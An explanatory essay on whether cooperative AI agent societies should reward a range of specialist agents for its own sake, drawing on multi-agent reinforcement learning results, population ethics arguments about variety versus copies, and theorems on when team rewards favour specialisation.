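# Rewarding a diversity of specialist agents in a cooperative agent society

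## Agent societies, specialists and collective utility

A cooperative agent society is a group of AI agents that act together under a shared objective. The agents may be programs that run on a language model, robots, or players in a simulated game. Some societies consist of many copies of one good agent, while others divide the work among specialists. An engineer choosing between these designs will usually ask which one gets more done. Another question, as much philosophical as technical, is whether a wide range of specialists is valuable in itself, so that the shared objective should reward it even where a uniform society would produce more.

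### Two societies at work

Google DeepMind has built an agent society for research mathematicians. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants upper bounds for variants of the moving sofa problem, which concerns the largest shape that can get round the corners of a corridor. The user agrees on goals with a project coordinator agent, which then opens a separate line of work for each goal, each with its own coordinator. One of these coordinators has a literature agent find the earlier papers and extract the exact statements of their results. Another has a reasoning agent prove that a planned computation would give a rigorous bound, and only then creates a coding agent to write the software and its tests. The agents share files and send each other messages.

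All of them run on commercially available language models with no special training. Instructions and tools make one agent a librarian and another a programmer. *OPTScientist* (2026), a system that searches for better algorithms for training language models, divides the work similarly. A theorist proposes hypotheses, a designer turns them into candidate programs, an engineer compiles and runs them, and a reviewer scores the results.

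Robots can learn to divide work without being assigned roles. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots to play football, mostly with two attackers against one defender. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Five times a second, each robot picks a skill (walk, dribble, kick or stop) and, unless it stops, one of eight directions. Scoring a goal adds 1,000 points and conceding one subtracts 1,000. The researchers also gave small rewards for moving the ball forward and penalties for behaviour such as crowding another robot, but they gave no reward for passing or any other form of cooperation.

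The attackers learned to pass anyway. In one simulated game, an attacker waited on the ball until the defender came close, while its teammate moved ahead to receive the pass and shoot. Later in training, one attacker blocked the defender's path so the other could get round behind and play the ball forward. On a real ten-by-eight-metre pitch, the robots passed and scored against a defender that only chased the ball.

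### Specialists, kinds, copies and the collective score

A *specialist* is an agent that does one kind of work much better, or much more often, than the others do. An agent can do a kind of work more often without being better at it. The coding agent in the mathematics workspace does the programming, though it may be no better at it than the literature agent would be with the same tools. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) gives a clearer example. In some of the simulated five-a-side football teams trained for the study, one player became a goalkeeper, staying in its own goal area and intercepting repeated attacks, even though all the players were physically identical.

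*When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) cites a rule from earlier work on robots, under which a specialised agent holds one role for more than half of its working life. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but requiring some minimum time in a role seems right. The goalkeeper would very likely meet this requirement, while a robot that blocks a defender for a few seconds and then runs on to shoot would not.

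A *kind* is a class of agents similar enough to count as the same specialist, and a *copy* is an agent identical, or nearly identical, to another in the society. How similar is enough depends on how finely we classify agents. An algebraist and a geometer are two kinds of mathematician, or one kind of scientist. This choice matters a good deal when measuring diversity. Running the same model again with the same instructions and tools produces another copy, which may add to the society's output but doesn't increase the range of kinds.

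*Collective utility* is the single score by which outcomes for the whole society are ranked. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, give a general form for such a score in settings where *N* agents spread their effort over *M* tasks. Write *r*ᵢⱼ for the effort that agent *i* puts into task *j*, where each agent has at most one unit to spend in all, and *a*ⱼ for the list of everyone's efforts on task *j*. A function *T*ⱼ turns that list into a score for the task, and an outer function *U* combines the task scores into one number for the team:

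*R* = *U*(*T*₁(*a*₁), …, *T*ₘ(*a*ₘ)), with *m* = *M*

If *T* and *U* are both sums, then *R* is the sum of all the *r*ᵢⱼ, as is common in reinforcement learning. Four agents that spend their full budgets then score 4 whether they all work on one task or take one each. With other choices of *T* and *U*, *R* depends on how the agents divide the labour.

A training reward can differ from the collective utility. Su and his co-workers give the football robots a small reward whenever the ball moves forward, even though that isn't the aim of the game, because goals are rare and the robots learn faster with more frequent feedback. Similarly, a designer might add a *diversity term* to an objective, which raises the score as the range of specialists grows, whatever they produce. The formula alone doesn't show whether the designer values diversity for its own sake or only finds it useful during training.

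### By-product, means or end

People who say that a society of agents "should be diverse" may have any of three claims in mind.

They may mean that diversity is a by-product of good teamwork. If the team is rewarded for the result, different roles will appear where the task calls for them. The football robots support this, since their reward covered goals, ball movement and safe conduct, and the roles of passer and receiver emerged in training on their own. This evidence is limited to very small teams, because Su and colleagues concentrated on games of one or two attackers against one defender. The claim also doesn't hold everywhere. In the simulated games of Bettini and colleagues, teams whose players all had to follow one policy (a rule that maps what a player observes to what it does) often ended up chasing the ball in a pack.

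They may mean that diversity is a means to better output, and that a designer should promote it for that reason. Bettini and colleagues tested this by holding teams at different levels of behavioural difference throughout training. In two-a-side games without kicking, teams held at 0.2 on their scale did better than teams held at 0.1 or 0.5. In the five-a-side game with kicking, teams with no limit on their diversity drifted to extreme levels and failed to learn the task. Each comparison rests on three training runs, so the exact optimum deserves little weight, but the pattern is what one would expect if diversity is a means, since the best amount depends on the task and exceeding it does harm. The goalkeeper belongs partly under each of these two claims, because nobody told any player to keep goal but the researchers did force the players to differ.

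Or they may mean that diversity is an *end*, which is the claim in question here. On this view, a wide range of specialists is valuable for its own sake, and the collective objective should reward it even if that means somewhat less output.

Suppose an engineer finds a uniform team that scores as many goals as the mixed one, is just as robust and costs less to train. Someone who values diversity only as a means should then drop the diversity term, but someone who values it as an end will think the uniform team lacks something and will accept fewer goals, up to a point, to have it back.

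The experiments on mixed teams therefore bear on the end claim only indirectly, because they judge diversity by its effect on performance. Amir and colleagues ask when a team of different agents will outperform the best uniform one, and they count extra coordination and harder learning among the drawbacks of diversity. Huot and colleagues explicitly say that they do not take diversity to be always desirable, because uniform teams may do better on some tasks. Even if mixed teams always performed better, a critic of the end claim could accept the results as evidence that diversity is an excellent means. If they always performed worse, a defender could reply that the results only show how much performance is lost by keeping diversity. Experiments can measure that loss and show where there is none, but whether diversity is worth the loss depends on arguments about value.

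### Different networks and different behaviour

Rewarding diversity requires first defining what should differ between agents. The neural network, the trained function that turns an agent's observations into actions, is the wrong thing to compare, because one network can produce different behaviours and several networks can produce the same behaviour.

Amir and colleagues show the first of these in a small simulation. Agents have to reach goals, and the reward depends on the goal that the team covers worst, so they do best by splitting up. Agents with separate networks do this. Agents that share a network and can see the goals but not one another tend to move to the midpoint between the goals and cover neither well. The researchers then gave the agents that shared a network a sensor for detecting nearby teammates. As the sensor's range grew, the advantage of separate networks dwindled, because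 agents running the same network could detect each other and choose different goals. Giving each agent its own number as an input can have the same effect, since the network can learn to act differently for each number. With language models, the input that differs is usually the prompt, as in the mathematics workspace.

Conversely, giving agents separate networks does not guarantee that they will behave differently. In the same simulation, some rewards peaked only when every agent went to the same goal, so agents with separate networks had to learn to act alike. The only difference was that they took longer to learn this than agents that shared a network from the start. Huot and colleagues therefore compare language-model agents by their scores on a common set of prompts, not by their internal parameters. They found that pools of real language models behaved in much less varied ways than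 synthetic societies of specialists that they had designed at the same size. A society assembled from ten companies' models could be closer to a *monoculture*, a society of copies of one kind, than one would expect from its list of suppliers.

"Different behaviour" can mean that agents have different dispositions or only that they are in different circumstances. Two football robots with the same network do different things because they stand in different places. If one were put where the other was, with the same recent history, it would do what the other did. The simulated goalkeeper, however, differs from its teammates in its dispositions. When Bettini and colleagues worked out what each player would have done from its teammates' positions, the goalkeeper still headed for its own goal.

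Under the definition given above, a specialist differs lastingly from other agents in what it does, whatever produces the difference. The literature agent and the coding agent are therefore two kinds, even if one language model runs both, because each keeps its own instructions and tools, which keep their work separate. The two attacking robots are copies that share out the work of the moment. Amir et al. instead call a team heterogeneous whenever its members allocate their effort differently, which is a natural choice for predicting reward. But a difference that vanishes when two agents swap places seems too slight to value to someone who values a range of specialists as an end in itself.

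### Societies H and V

Comparing two societies of six agents each isolates the end claim. Society H (homogeneous) has six copies of the best available specialist. Society V (varied) has two agents of each of three kinds, one of which is the best specialist.

| Society | Members | Contribution of each agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | six copies of one kind | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 60 |
| V | two agents of each of three kinds | 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 54 |

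Under a plain sum, H scores 6 units higher than V, which is a tenth of H's total. A diversity term reverses that ranking only if it adds over 6 units more to V than to H. V also contains copies, with two agents of each kind, so the comparison is about the range of kinds, not whether every agent is unique.

The numbers stand for everything an agent adds, including its help to the others. They are artificial because they assume that the sixth proof agent contributes as much as the first. In a real mathematics workspace, six proof agents with nobody to write code would soon get in each other's way, and the sixth would contribute less. V can't be defended here on the grounds that its members would complement one another or cope better with surprises, because any such benefit would already be included in its total of 54. Anyone who still prefers V given these totals must think that variety is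 worth giving up 6 units.

The units can measure output or welfare, depending on the question. If a contribution of 10 is output, such as theorems proved, goals scored or working software, choosing V means accepting that less work gets done, and the loss falls on whoever wanted the work. If it is welfare, meaning how well things go for the agent itself (assuming things can go well or badly for it), choosing V means choosing a society whose members are worse off on average. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but a loss of welfare needs a different justification from a loss of output.

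## Whether diversity is worth having for its own sake

Anyone who would choose society V over society H, even though V has the lower total, must think that diversity has *final value* (value as an end) and not only *instrumental value* (value as a means).

Diversity is an odd thing to value for its own sake, because no individual has it. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, point out that it makes little sense to ask how diverse a single frog is, except in its gut microbes, but that it does make sense to ask how diverse a frog and a human are together. Any value diversity has therefore belongs to the group, and much of the dispute is about whether diversity can make a group better without making any of its members better off.

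### Why standard principles favour copies

The philosopher William MacAskill compares two worlds, Variety and Homogeneity, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of his work with Christian Tarsney. In Variety, a vast number of individuals lead very good lives, some modestly better than others, and hardly any two individuals are alike in body, personality, interests or talents. Homogeneity has the same number of individuals, all exact copies of the best-off individual in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, and that a future with one sort of life repeated as often as physics allows would be impoverished.

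Two principles that almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept imply the opposite. (Population ethics asks how to rank outcomes in which different individuals, or different numbers of them, exist.) *Pareto* is the principle that an outcome better for someone and worse for no one is better. *Anonymity* is the principle that only the list of welfare levels matters, not who has which. The argument works just as well for six agents as for a whole world, if the numbers for H and V stand for welfare:

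| Society | Kinds | Welfare of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| V | three | 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 |
| V* | three | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| H | one | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |

Let V* be a society with the same agents as V, each of the same kind as before, but with every agent's welfare raised to 10, the level of the best-off in V. Four agents are better off in V* than in V and two are equally well off, so by Pareto V* is better than V. V* and H have the same welfare levels, six tens, so by anonymity they are equally good. H is therefore better than V. H, the society of copies, would still be better even if the four worse-off agents in V were only slightly below the best-off.

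The argument doesn't depend on adding up welfare, so switching from totals to averages doesn't avoid its conclusion. Formal welfarism, MacAskill's term for the view that only welfare levels count, requires a theory to either rank the copies higher or leave the two unranked.

Someone who prefers V can reject anonymity because V* has three kinds and H has one. Rejecting anonymity is enough to defend this preference if changing an agent's kind always replaces it with a different agent. But if a literature agent remains the same individual after it receives a mathematician's instructions, we could convert everyone in V to the best kind, raising the welfare of the less well-off and making nobody worse off. Pareto alone would then imply that the uniform society is better. MacAskill therefore restricts both principles to comparisons that hold the types of individuals fixed. He points out that people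 who value the natural environment for its own sake already need a similar restriction, since they deny that a slightly happier world with a ruined environment must be better.

Human societies have rarely had to choose between diversity and welfare, because institutions that enforced uniformity also tended to make people worse off. With digital minds, however, a civilisation could search for the design that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and run as many copies as its hardware allowed. On almost every existing theory, the best possible future would then consist of copies of that design, which MacAskill calls the monoculture problem.

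### Four arguments for variety

MacAskill first asks us to imagine a moment more wonderful than anything humanity has experienced, one for which a person would give up years of ordinary happiness. A second moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce. A world that maximises welfare would repeat the second moment almost endlessly and never contain the first, which he finds a tremendous loss.

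A long tradition also supports his view. The *principle of plenitude*, which he associates with Plato, Plotinus, Leibniz and Lovejoy, holds that a good and all-powerful God would want to create many forms of worthwhile life, not only the best one. Aquinas granted that an angel is better than a stone, but denied that two angels are therefore better than an angel and a stone. Baum and Owe, who take Aquinas's remark from Thomas Hurka, suggest that an angel and a stone may even be better than an angel and a deity, because an angel differs more from a stone than from a deity.

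The tradition shows that the intuition is old, but it is less helpful about what diversity requires giving up. An all-powerful creator can make the stone without making fewer angels, but when an engineer has hardware for only six agents, each weaker specialist takes a place that a stronger one could have filled. Aquinas's example does fit the engineer's problem, because it fixes the number of things at two.

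Another argument comes from MacAskill, who thinks that most people offered an enormously long life would choose many kinds of wonderful experience over repeating the single best one, even if they were guaranteed not to get bored. If variety is desirable within a life, it may be desirable across lives too. He connects the two through a test of impartiality, credited to C. I. Lewis and Hare, in which you judge an outcome by imagining that you will live through every life in it. Applying this test to society H means imagining living the same life six times.

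A critic might doubt the step from one life to many, because in a long life one person has all the experiences, whereas no agent in H goes through the sequence or remembers what happened to the others. MacAskill allows that the right trade-offs across lives may differ from those within a life. He claims only that our preference for variety in our own lives should count for something.

A third argument is based on works of art and achievements. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and each further replica seems to add less. Reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that lives and experiences may be like this too. Of his arguments, this one is the most relevant to specialists, since achievements depend on skills. But the examples are about the first statue and the first expedition, not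 about having many kinds of sculptor or explorer. Someone could value a new theorem without caring whether the society that proved it had one kind of agent or three.

Finally, valuing variety can help a theory avoid some problems in population ethics. One is the *Repugnant Conclusion*, that for any population of excellent lives, some enormous population of lives barely worth living would be better. MacAskill's Saturation View avoids it by letting near-duplicates add less and less value, with a limit on their total. This argument will persuade only people who are troubled by those problems and see no easier way to avoid them.

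It also gives little reason to choose society V. MacAskill explains in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that a copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first. On the version he favours, the discount for copies becomes substantial only when there are a great many of them. Six agents are far too few, so a designer could accept his whole theory and still choose H.

### Setting usefulness aside

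The Forethought draft considers two obvious ways to explain away the preference for Variety, both of which treat variety as only a means. Variety usually helps people explore and learn, so we may have come to treat it as good in itself. Or we may be unsure what is valuable and want a varied world so that at least some of it turns out well. MacAskill answers that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for both. This is a fair report of his intuition, but it won't persuade anyone who suspects that the intuition is a habit left over from cases where variety was useful.

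Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, tries to construct an example in which diversity isn't useful. In his Copied Colonies case, an advanced society sends vessels of frozen embryos to distant stars, where robots will raise the embryos and each vessel will start a permanent colony of about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, every vessel carries genetic copies of the same million embryos, while under the Unique Plan, each vessel carries a different million. The Identical Plan is much easier, so it produces many more colonies, all full of people whose lives are worth living.

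One reason to prefer the Unique Plan is that a misfortune that destroys one population may spare a different one. Livermore stipulates that the Identical Plan can still be expected to leave more colonies, and that this holds even for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. Another reason is that colonists who knew of many near-copies elsewhere might think less of their own projects. Livermore stipulates that they don't mind. He also measures their welfare by their pleasure or actual preferences, so it isn't lower just because they *ought* to mind. Total welfare is then higher under the Identical Plan, and the only thing left in favour of the Unique Plan is that its people have more varied experiences. Livermore thinks this is still a reason to choose it.

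Copied Colonies also avoids a problem with Homogeneity that a reader raised in the comments on Forethought's newsletter. If everyone is a copy of one person with one life history, their memories of friends and lovers must be false, because those other people don't exist. Without this deception, everyone lives among duplicates of themselves and is probably much less happy. The reader concluded that we prefer a diverse world because it is better for the people in it. In Copied Colonies, everyone has a million distinct neighbours, and the duplicates live around other stars.

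This makes the example cleaner but the intuition weaker. A commenter on MacAskill's replies doubted that a universe of copies of an improved Earth would be obviously worse than a more pluralistic one, and the Identical Plan is close to such a universe of copies. Repetition seems to matter less when the thing repeated contains plenty of variety. If so, someone who dislikes a thousand copies of one proof agent may not mind a thousand copies of a well-mixed mathematics workspace.

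Livermore's stipulations also do little to remove moral uncertainty. A person who isn't sure that pleasure or preference is all that matters can still favour the Unique Plan as a hedge. And people may struggle to follow the stipulations, because insurance is such a good reason for variety that it could keep influencing them after they agree to ignore it.

Livermore's comparison with equality is more helpful. In a society where nobody minds inequality and an extra pound benefits the rich as much as the poor, redistributing money would not change total welfare, but an egalitarian would still prefer a more equal distribution. Livermore's view, which he calls heteric welfarism, treats the spread of welfare over kinds of experience as egalitarians treat its spread over people. The comparison shows that the view is coherent, but whether variety really is such a value still depends on the intuition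 about the colonies.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) responds to an instrumental defence of moral diversity by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. They argue that a society achieves more goals when its members care intensely about different things, that unusual moral visions occasionally prove to be advances, and that people benefit from choosing priorities that suit their skills and temperaments. Schwitzgebel does not dispute these benefits but thinks diversity would be valuable without them.

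He asks us to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. Would we prefer it to be a sterile rock, a planet of microbes, or one with creatures as varied as Earth's? If some of the creatures could make art and tell jokes, would we want them all to think alike, or to have different skills, passions and ideas? He expects us to choose the richer planet each time. Our own benefit can't explain this choice. He doesn't think beauty fully explains it either, because aesthetic value requires at least an imagined spectator, and he would value the planet's diversity without one.

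Schwitzgebel admits that he has stated his view vividly without arguing for it. His example also changes more than the amount of variety, since a planet of foxes and bees probably has more feeling in it than a planet of microbes. When he turns to differences in skills and ideas, the planet's distance rules out any usefulness to us, but the inhabitants might still lead better lives because they have neighbours unlike themselves. Copied Colonies is a better test of final value because it holds the inhabitants' welfare constant.

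A reader of Schwitzgebel's post also worried that, if a moral dilemma has one correct answer, it matters more that people get it right than that they give a range of answers. Similarly, a designer can want both proof agents and coding agents for their own sake without wanting some of the proofs to be invalid.

### A capsule, a box and a genie

Baum and Owe test the value of diversity in general, not just the diversity of lives. They suppose that the universe is about to be destroyed and that humanity can save a few objects in an indestructible capsule, which nobody will ever open. If only household objects were available, Baum and Owe would send a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups.

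This preference for one of each object might depend on the objects' connection with human civilisation, just as Napoleon's hat is valuable because Napoleon wore it. To remove that connection, Baum and Owe switch to a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, invented things we know nothing about except that they differ. They also let a random process choose the contents. They still hope for one of each, and conclude that diversity is valuable in itself in at least some cases.

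Nobody gives anything up in this example, so even a very faint preference is enough to decide the choice. The example can therefore help show whether diversity has any value at all, but not how much.

Baum and Owe also use the capsule to reply to Patrick Shin, who argued that it would be absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of violent bank robbers, or of their hostages. Shin inferred that racial diversity matters only in certain settings, such as education, and so has no value in itself. Baum and Owe answer that they would prefer a racially diverse three if three robbers had to be the last people in existence and the robbers' lives would go equally well either way. During an actual robbery, the danger to the hostages would keep anyone from thinking about diversity, so Shin's example can't rule out that diversity has a small value in itself. But anyone who finds the gang's diversity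 irrelevant may well find it irrelevant in the capsule too, and Baum and Owe have no further argument for that person.

In Mathieu Bouville's example, a government could increase diversity in prisons by imprisoning more women, who are underrepresented there. Baum and Owe accept that this is a good reason to think other values can outweigh diversity, but diversity could still have some value.

Bouville also observed that a population of mostly healthy, intelligent people becomes more diverse if more of them are sick or stupid. Sahotra Sarkar made a similar point about poverty in a wealthy population. On this point, Baum and Owe distinguish differences in type from differences in amount. People who value biodiversity want different species, and would see no gain if one of two ecosystems with 2,000 creatures each had only 1,000 instead.

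The agents in Society V differ both in kind and in how much they contribute. Only the difference in kind could plausibly be worth having for its own sake. A diversity term that also rewarded unequal performance would reward the designer for adding incompetent agents.

Variety among bad things is harder to judge. If the capsule had to hold three people in excruciating pain, Baum and Owe tentatively think it would be better if they all had the same type of pain. MacAskill has a weak intuition in the same direction, while Livermore thinks we should treat suffering the same whether it is common or rare. None of them thinks variety makes suffering better. By analogy, a society shouldn't earn credit for adding specialists in forgery and blackmail.

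Even good things might become too diverse. Katie McShane imagined a natural world with so many different kinds of things that it had hardly any unity. Baum and Owe reply that the obvious problem with such a world is practical, because an ecosystem with too many unrelated species stops working well. They then imagine a box that maximises the diversity of whatever we put inside it and changes nothing else, so it can do no practical harm.

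On balance, they would use the box. They feel some pull towards a moderate amount of diversity, as with a painting that is neither too plain nor too messy. They discount this pull because it seems partly aesthetic, because excessive diversity does harm in real life, and because highly complex systems are hard for us to imagine.

This reply could help critics of final value. If experience of harmful excess distorts our intuitions about large amounts of diversity, experience of useful variety may distort our intuitions about small amounts, as they suspect. The box does support a practical point for engineers, though. If a society has so many specialists that they can't work together, its output will fall, and the collective score already includes that loss, so the designer needn't subtract it again through the diversity term.

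The last thought experiment is about how much diversity is worth. A genie will rearrange the entire cosmos into whatever configuration is morally best. If wellbeing were all that mattered, the genie might fill the universe with endless repetitions of one ideal pattern. Should we ask for less wellbeing and more diversity? Baum and Owe disagree. One would use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a small amount of the other values for it.

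If H and V differ in welfare, the tie-breaking view favours H. It favours variety only when the totals are equal, as with V* and H. The other view could in principle favour V, but it gives diversity only a small weight, and V's welfare is lower by a tenth of H's total, which is a large gap to offset. So two authors who are confident that diversity has value of its own would probably both choose the uniform society. A designer who prefers V must think that diversity matters considerably more than these authors do.

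### Whether anyone has to benefit

Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better. As MacAskill reports the objection, moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes a particular person's life worse. We could tell that person that the universe is now more varied, but nobody benefits from the variety.

*The Reified Referent* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops the objection with an example. Two people live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All of these experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other. The post argues that if we still think the first world is better, we are judging it on behalf of an imagined onlooker who can see into both rooms and prefers a mixture. It concludes that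 real individuals should not be made worse off to keep this imagined onlooker from being bored.

MacAskill replies that he never claimed the individuals in Variety were better off; his claim was about the pattern of value in the world. If every improvement had to benefit someone, then art, knowledge and the natural environment couldn't have final value either. That makes the objection harder to defend, but some critics accept the implication. *The Reified Referent* explicitly treats truth and biodiversity as valuable only for their effects on experience.

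Equality is a harder case for the objection. Suppose the two people in sealed rooms have welfare levels of 2 and 10. Neither feels the inequality, yet many of us would prefer a world where both had 6. Nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either. The post admits that this is puzzling, but suggests that a sum at least counts only what people feel, whereas a discount for similar joys depends on a relation that nobody feels. One commenter answered that choosing to add welfare up, average it or give priority to the worst-off is already a judgement from outside. An egalitarian could find that answer hard to resist, and the sealed-rooms case seems to count against variety only if it also counts against equality.

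A person who loses out for the sake of diversity can still object. Livermore acknowledges that his view can oppose a change that makes one person better off and harms nobody, if it reduces diversity enough. He compares this to the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism, which is that equality can improve when the better-off lose and nobody gains.

He also gives two cases that show when the complaint is strongest. In one, a medicine can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, homogeneous culture. Valuing diversity gives us a reason to save the small group, but Livermore thinks the principle of equal respect may override it. In the other, the scarce resource is a fertility treatment, so the decision has a large effect on who comes to exist, and he thinks diversity might take priority.

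Designers of agent societies can face either sort of decision. A designer who chooses V over H before building anything makes no agent worse off, since the extra copies in H will never exist. A designer who retrains a flourishing agent for work in which it will flourish less, just to widen the range of specialists, uses that agent as a means to a pattern (if the agent has welfare at all). Thornley's complaint is powerful against the second designer but much weaker against the first. If the loss is in output, the people who wanted the work may reasonably ask why they should accept that loss for a range of specialists that doesn't benefit them.

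### From lives and experiences to skills

Variety in skills is different from variety in lives or experiences. Livermore holds that only diversity of subjective experience has final value. A being has subjective experience if there is something it is like to be that being. On this view, the variety of sweets in a shop or genes in a population is useful at most, and if the agents have no experiences, the three kinds in society V have no final value that the single kind in H lacks.

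Livermore allows that AI systems could in theory have experiences, if consciousness doesn't require biology. The value of diversity would then be a reason to create systems with new kinds of experience, though the risks might outweigh that reason. But a range of skills would matter only as a rough guide to a range of experiences. He treats species diversity the same way, since members of different species may experience the world similarly. A literature agent and a coding agent that run on the same language model could have very different skills but nearly the same experiences, if they have any.

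MacAskill's account makes it easier to value a diversity of skills. The things whose variety matters must have a welfare level, but they might be whole lives, or events that make a life go better, rather than experiences. He counts achievements and the growth of knowledge among such events. A society could therefore be better because its members accomplish different kinds of things. But this applies only to agents for whom an achievement can be good, not to specialists that are merely tools.

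Baum and Owe's view has no such requirement. If a cup, a ball and a shoe are better than three cups, then a prover, a programmer and a librarian can be better than three provers, whether or not any of them feels anything. But this view counts far too many kinds of variety as valuable, since it implies that a society would also gain something from giving its agents a wider variety of names or file formats.

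Livermore similarly argues that people who value biological diversity in itself need to explain why it matters when so many other kinds of diversity don't. Schwitzgebel mentions skills, but the beings on his distant planet also play, argue and wonder about the stars, so his example doesn't show that skills would matter without the rest. MacAskill's point about achievements may offer a better explanation, since being able to prove theorems or keep goal is an accomplishment and a file format isn't. But someone who values accomplishments for what they mean to those who achieve them has no such reason to value the accomplishments of an agent with no inner life.

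An engineer who doubts that the agents have experiences or welfare is therefore left with something like Baum and Owe's view. It allows only a small diversity term for such agents, which should seldom override the interests of the people who need the society's work.

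## When an ordinary team reward already favours specialists

Before adding even a small diversity term, an engineer should check whether the society's ordinary reward already favours specialists. If it does, agents that learn well should divide the work on their own, and an extra term may push them to specialise more than is useful. If it doesn't, the engineer needs to know whether having a range of specialists would lower that reward.

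Amir and colleagues show how to check this from the reward formula introduced earlier, in which an inner function *T* scores each of *M* tasks from the efforts of *N* agents and an outer function *U* combines the scores. The *heterogeneity gain* is the best reward a team can get when its members may differ, minus the best it can get when they must all divide their effort in the same proportions, such as three quarters on one task and a quarter on another. The gain is never negative, because agents that are free to differ can still choose the same division.

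In the model, swapping two agents' efforts or two tasks' scores does not change the result, and extra effort never lowers it. The agents are therefore equally able, and any gain comes only from how they divide the work.

### Even and uneven effort

Whether there is a gain depends largely on whether a task goes better when a few agents do most of the work or when everyone does a little. *Majorization* is a precise way to say that one division of effort is more uneven than another. Given two lists of efforts with the same total, the first majorizes the second if its largest entry is at least as big as the second's, the sum of its two largest entries is at least as big, and so on. For example, (1, 0) majorizes (0.7, 0.3), which majorizes (0.5, 0.5). Moving effort from larger entries to smaller ones turns the first list into the second.

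A function is *Schur-convex* if its value never falls when the list becomes more uneven in this sense, and *Schur-concave* if its value never rises. Either property is strict if the value always changes unless the new list just reorders the old one. The sum of squares is strictly Schur-convex, since (1, 0) gives 1 and (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5. The sum of square roots is strictly Schur-concave, since the same two lists give 1 and about 1.41. A plain sum is both, though not strictly, because it depends only on the total.

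Some scores apply the same function to each agent's effort on a task and add up the results. Such a score is strictly Schur-convex if each further bit of an agent's effort adds more than the last, and strictly Schur-concave if each further bit adds less.

### Three theorems

Amir and colleagues prove three theorems about teams of two or more agents that can divide their effort in any proportion among two or more tasks.

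By Theorem 3.1, the heterogeneity gain is positive if every inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the team's reward rises whenever any task score rises. The exception is when identical agents can do their best only by putting all their effort into a single task.

Suppose two identical agents do best by each giving half their effort to each of two tasks. Now let one agent work only on the first task and the other only on the second. Each task still receives one unit of effort, but from one agent instead of two, so both task scores rise, and so does the reward. The general proof extends this to more agents by assigning as many as possible to a single task each and having the rest supply the remaining fractions of effort.

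The exception matters because specialising gains nothing if identical agents can already get the best score by all working on one task. If the inner function is the sum of squares and the outer function is a plain sum, two agents score 2 whether they work on the same task or take one each. If the outer function instead adds up the square roots of the task scores, identical agents get about 1.41 however they divide their effort, while two specialists get 2. The square roots make a second completed task worth more than extra progress on the first.

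Theorem 3.2 shows that if every inner function is Schur-concave, identical agents can do as well as any mixed team, whatever the outer function. Giving each agent in a mixed team the team's average effort on each task keeps every task's total the same but spreads the effort evenly, so no task score falls and neither does the reward. The plain sum of efforts meets this condition.

Theorem 3.3 is about the outer function and needs more assumptions. Task scores must never be negative, a task that receives no effort must score zero, and the scores must always add up to the same constant. If the outer function is then strictly Schur-convex, the gain is again zero. Such a function is highest when one task has the entire total and the others score zero, and identical agents can achieve this by all working on that task.

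The constant-total condition holds when each task's score is the average effort that agents put into it, but fails when the score is the largest effort by any one agent, because assigning agents to different tasks then raises the total. Suppose two agents face two tasks scored by the largest effort, and the outer function is the sum of squares. Identical agents can get at most 1, while specialists get 2, even though the outer function is strictly Schur-convex. An engineer therefore can't rule out a gain from specialisation by looking at the outer function alone.

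### Two agents and two tasks

The simplest case with a gain from specialisation has two agents and two tasks. Each task's score is the largest effort any one agent puts into it (the inner maximum), and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores (the outer minimum). This suits a job that needs one fully committed agent on each part and is worth only as much as its weakest part. A mathematics project that needs both a literature search and a working program roughly fits this description.

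If identical agents give a share *c* of their effort to the first task, they give 1 − *c* to the second. Their reward is the lower share, which is at most 1/2, when they split their effort equally. Specialists can each take one task, so both tasks score 1 and the reward is 1, a gain of 1/2.

With an inner mean instead, a task's score is the average effort that the agents put into it. The two averages add up to 1, so the lower one can't be more than 1/2, whether or not the agents specialise. Identical agents reach 1/2 by dividing their effort equally between the two tasks, so the gain is zero.

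This changes if an agent can't split its effort between tasks. Identical agents must then all choose the same task, so the other gets no effort and the reward is 0. Specialists who take one task each still get 1/2. Many real agents have this limit at any given moment. A robot, for example, can't chase two opponents in opposite directions.

### Gains for the minimum, mean and maximum

Amir and colleagues work out the gain separately for every combination of minimum, mean and maximum, because neither the minimum nor the maximum generally meets the strict conditions in Theorem 3.1. The table gives their results for teams with at least as many agents as tasks. "Whole" effort means that each agent must choose one task.

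| Outer function | Effort | Inner minimum | Inner mean | Inner maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | divisible | 0 | 0 | (*M* − 1)/*M* |
| Minimum | whole | 0 | ⌊*N*/*M*⌋/*N* | 1 |
| Mean | divisible | 0 | 0 | (*M* − 1)/*M* |
| Mean | whole | 0 | 0 | (*M* − 1)/*M* |
| Maximum | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The brackets in ⌊*N*/*M*⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. For example, eleven agents with two tasks can put at least five on each, so the gain in that cell is 5/11.

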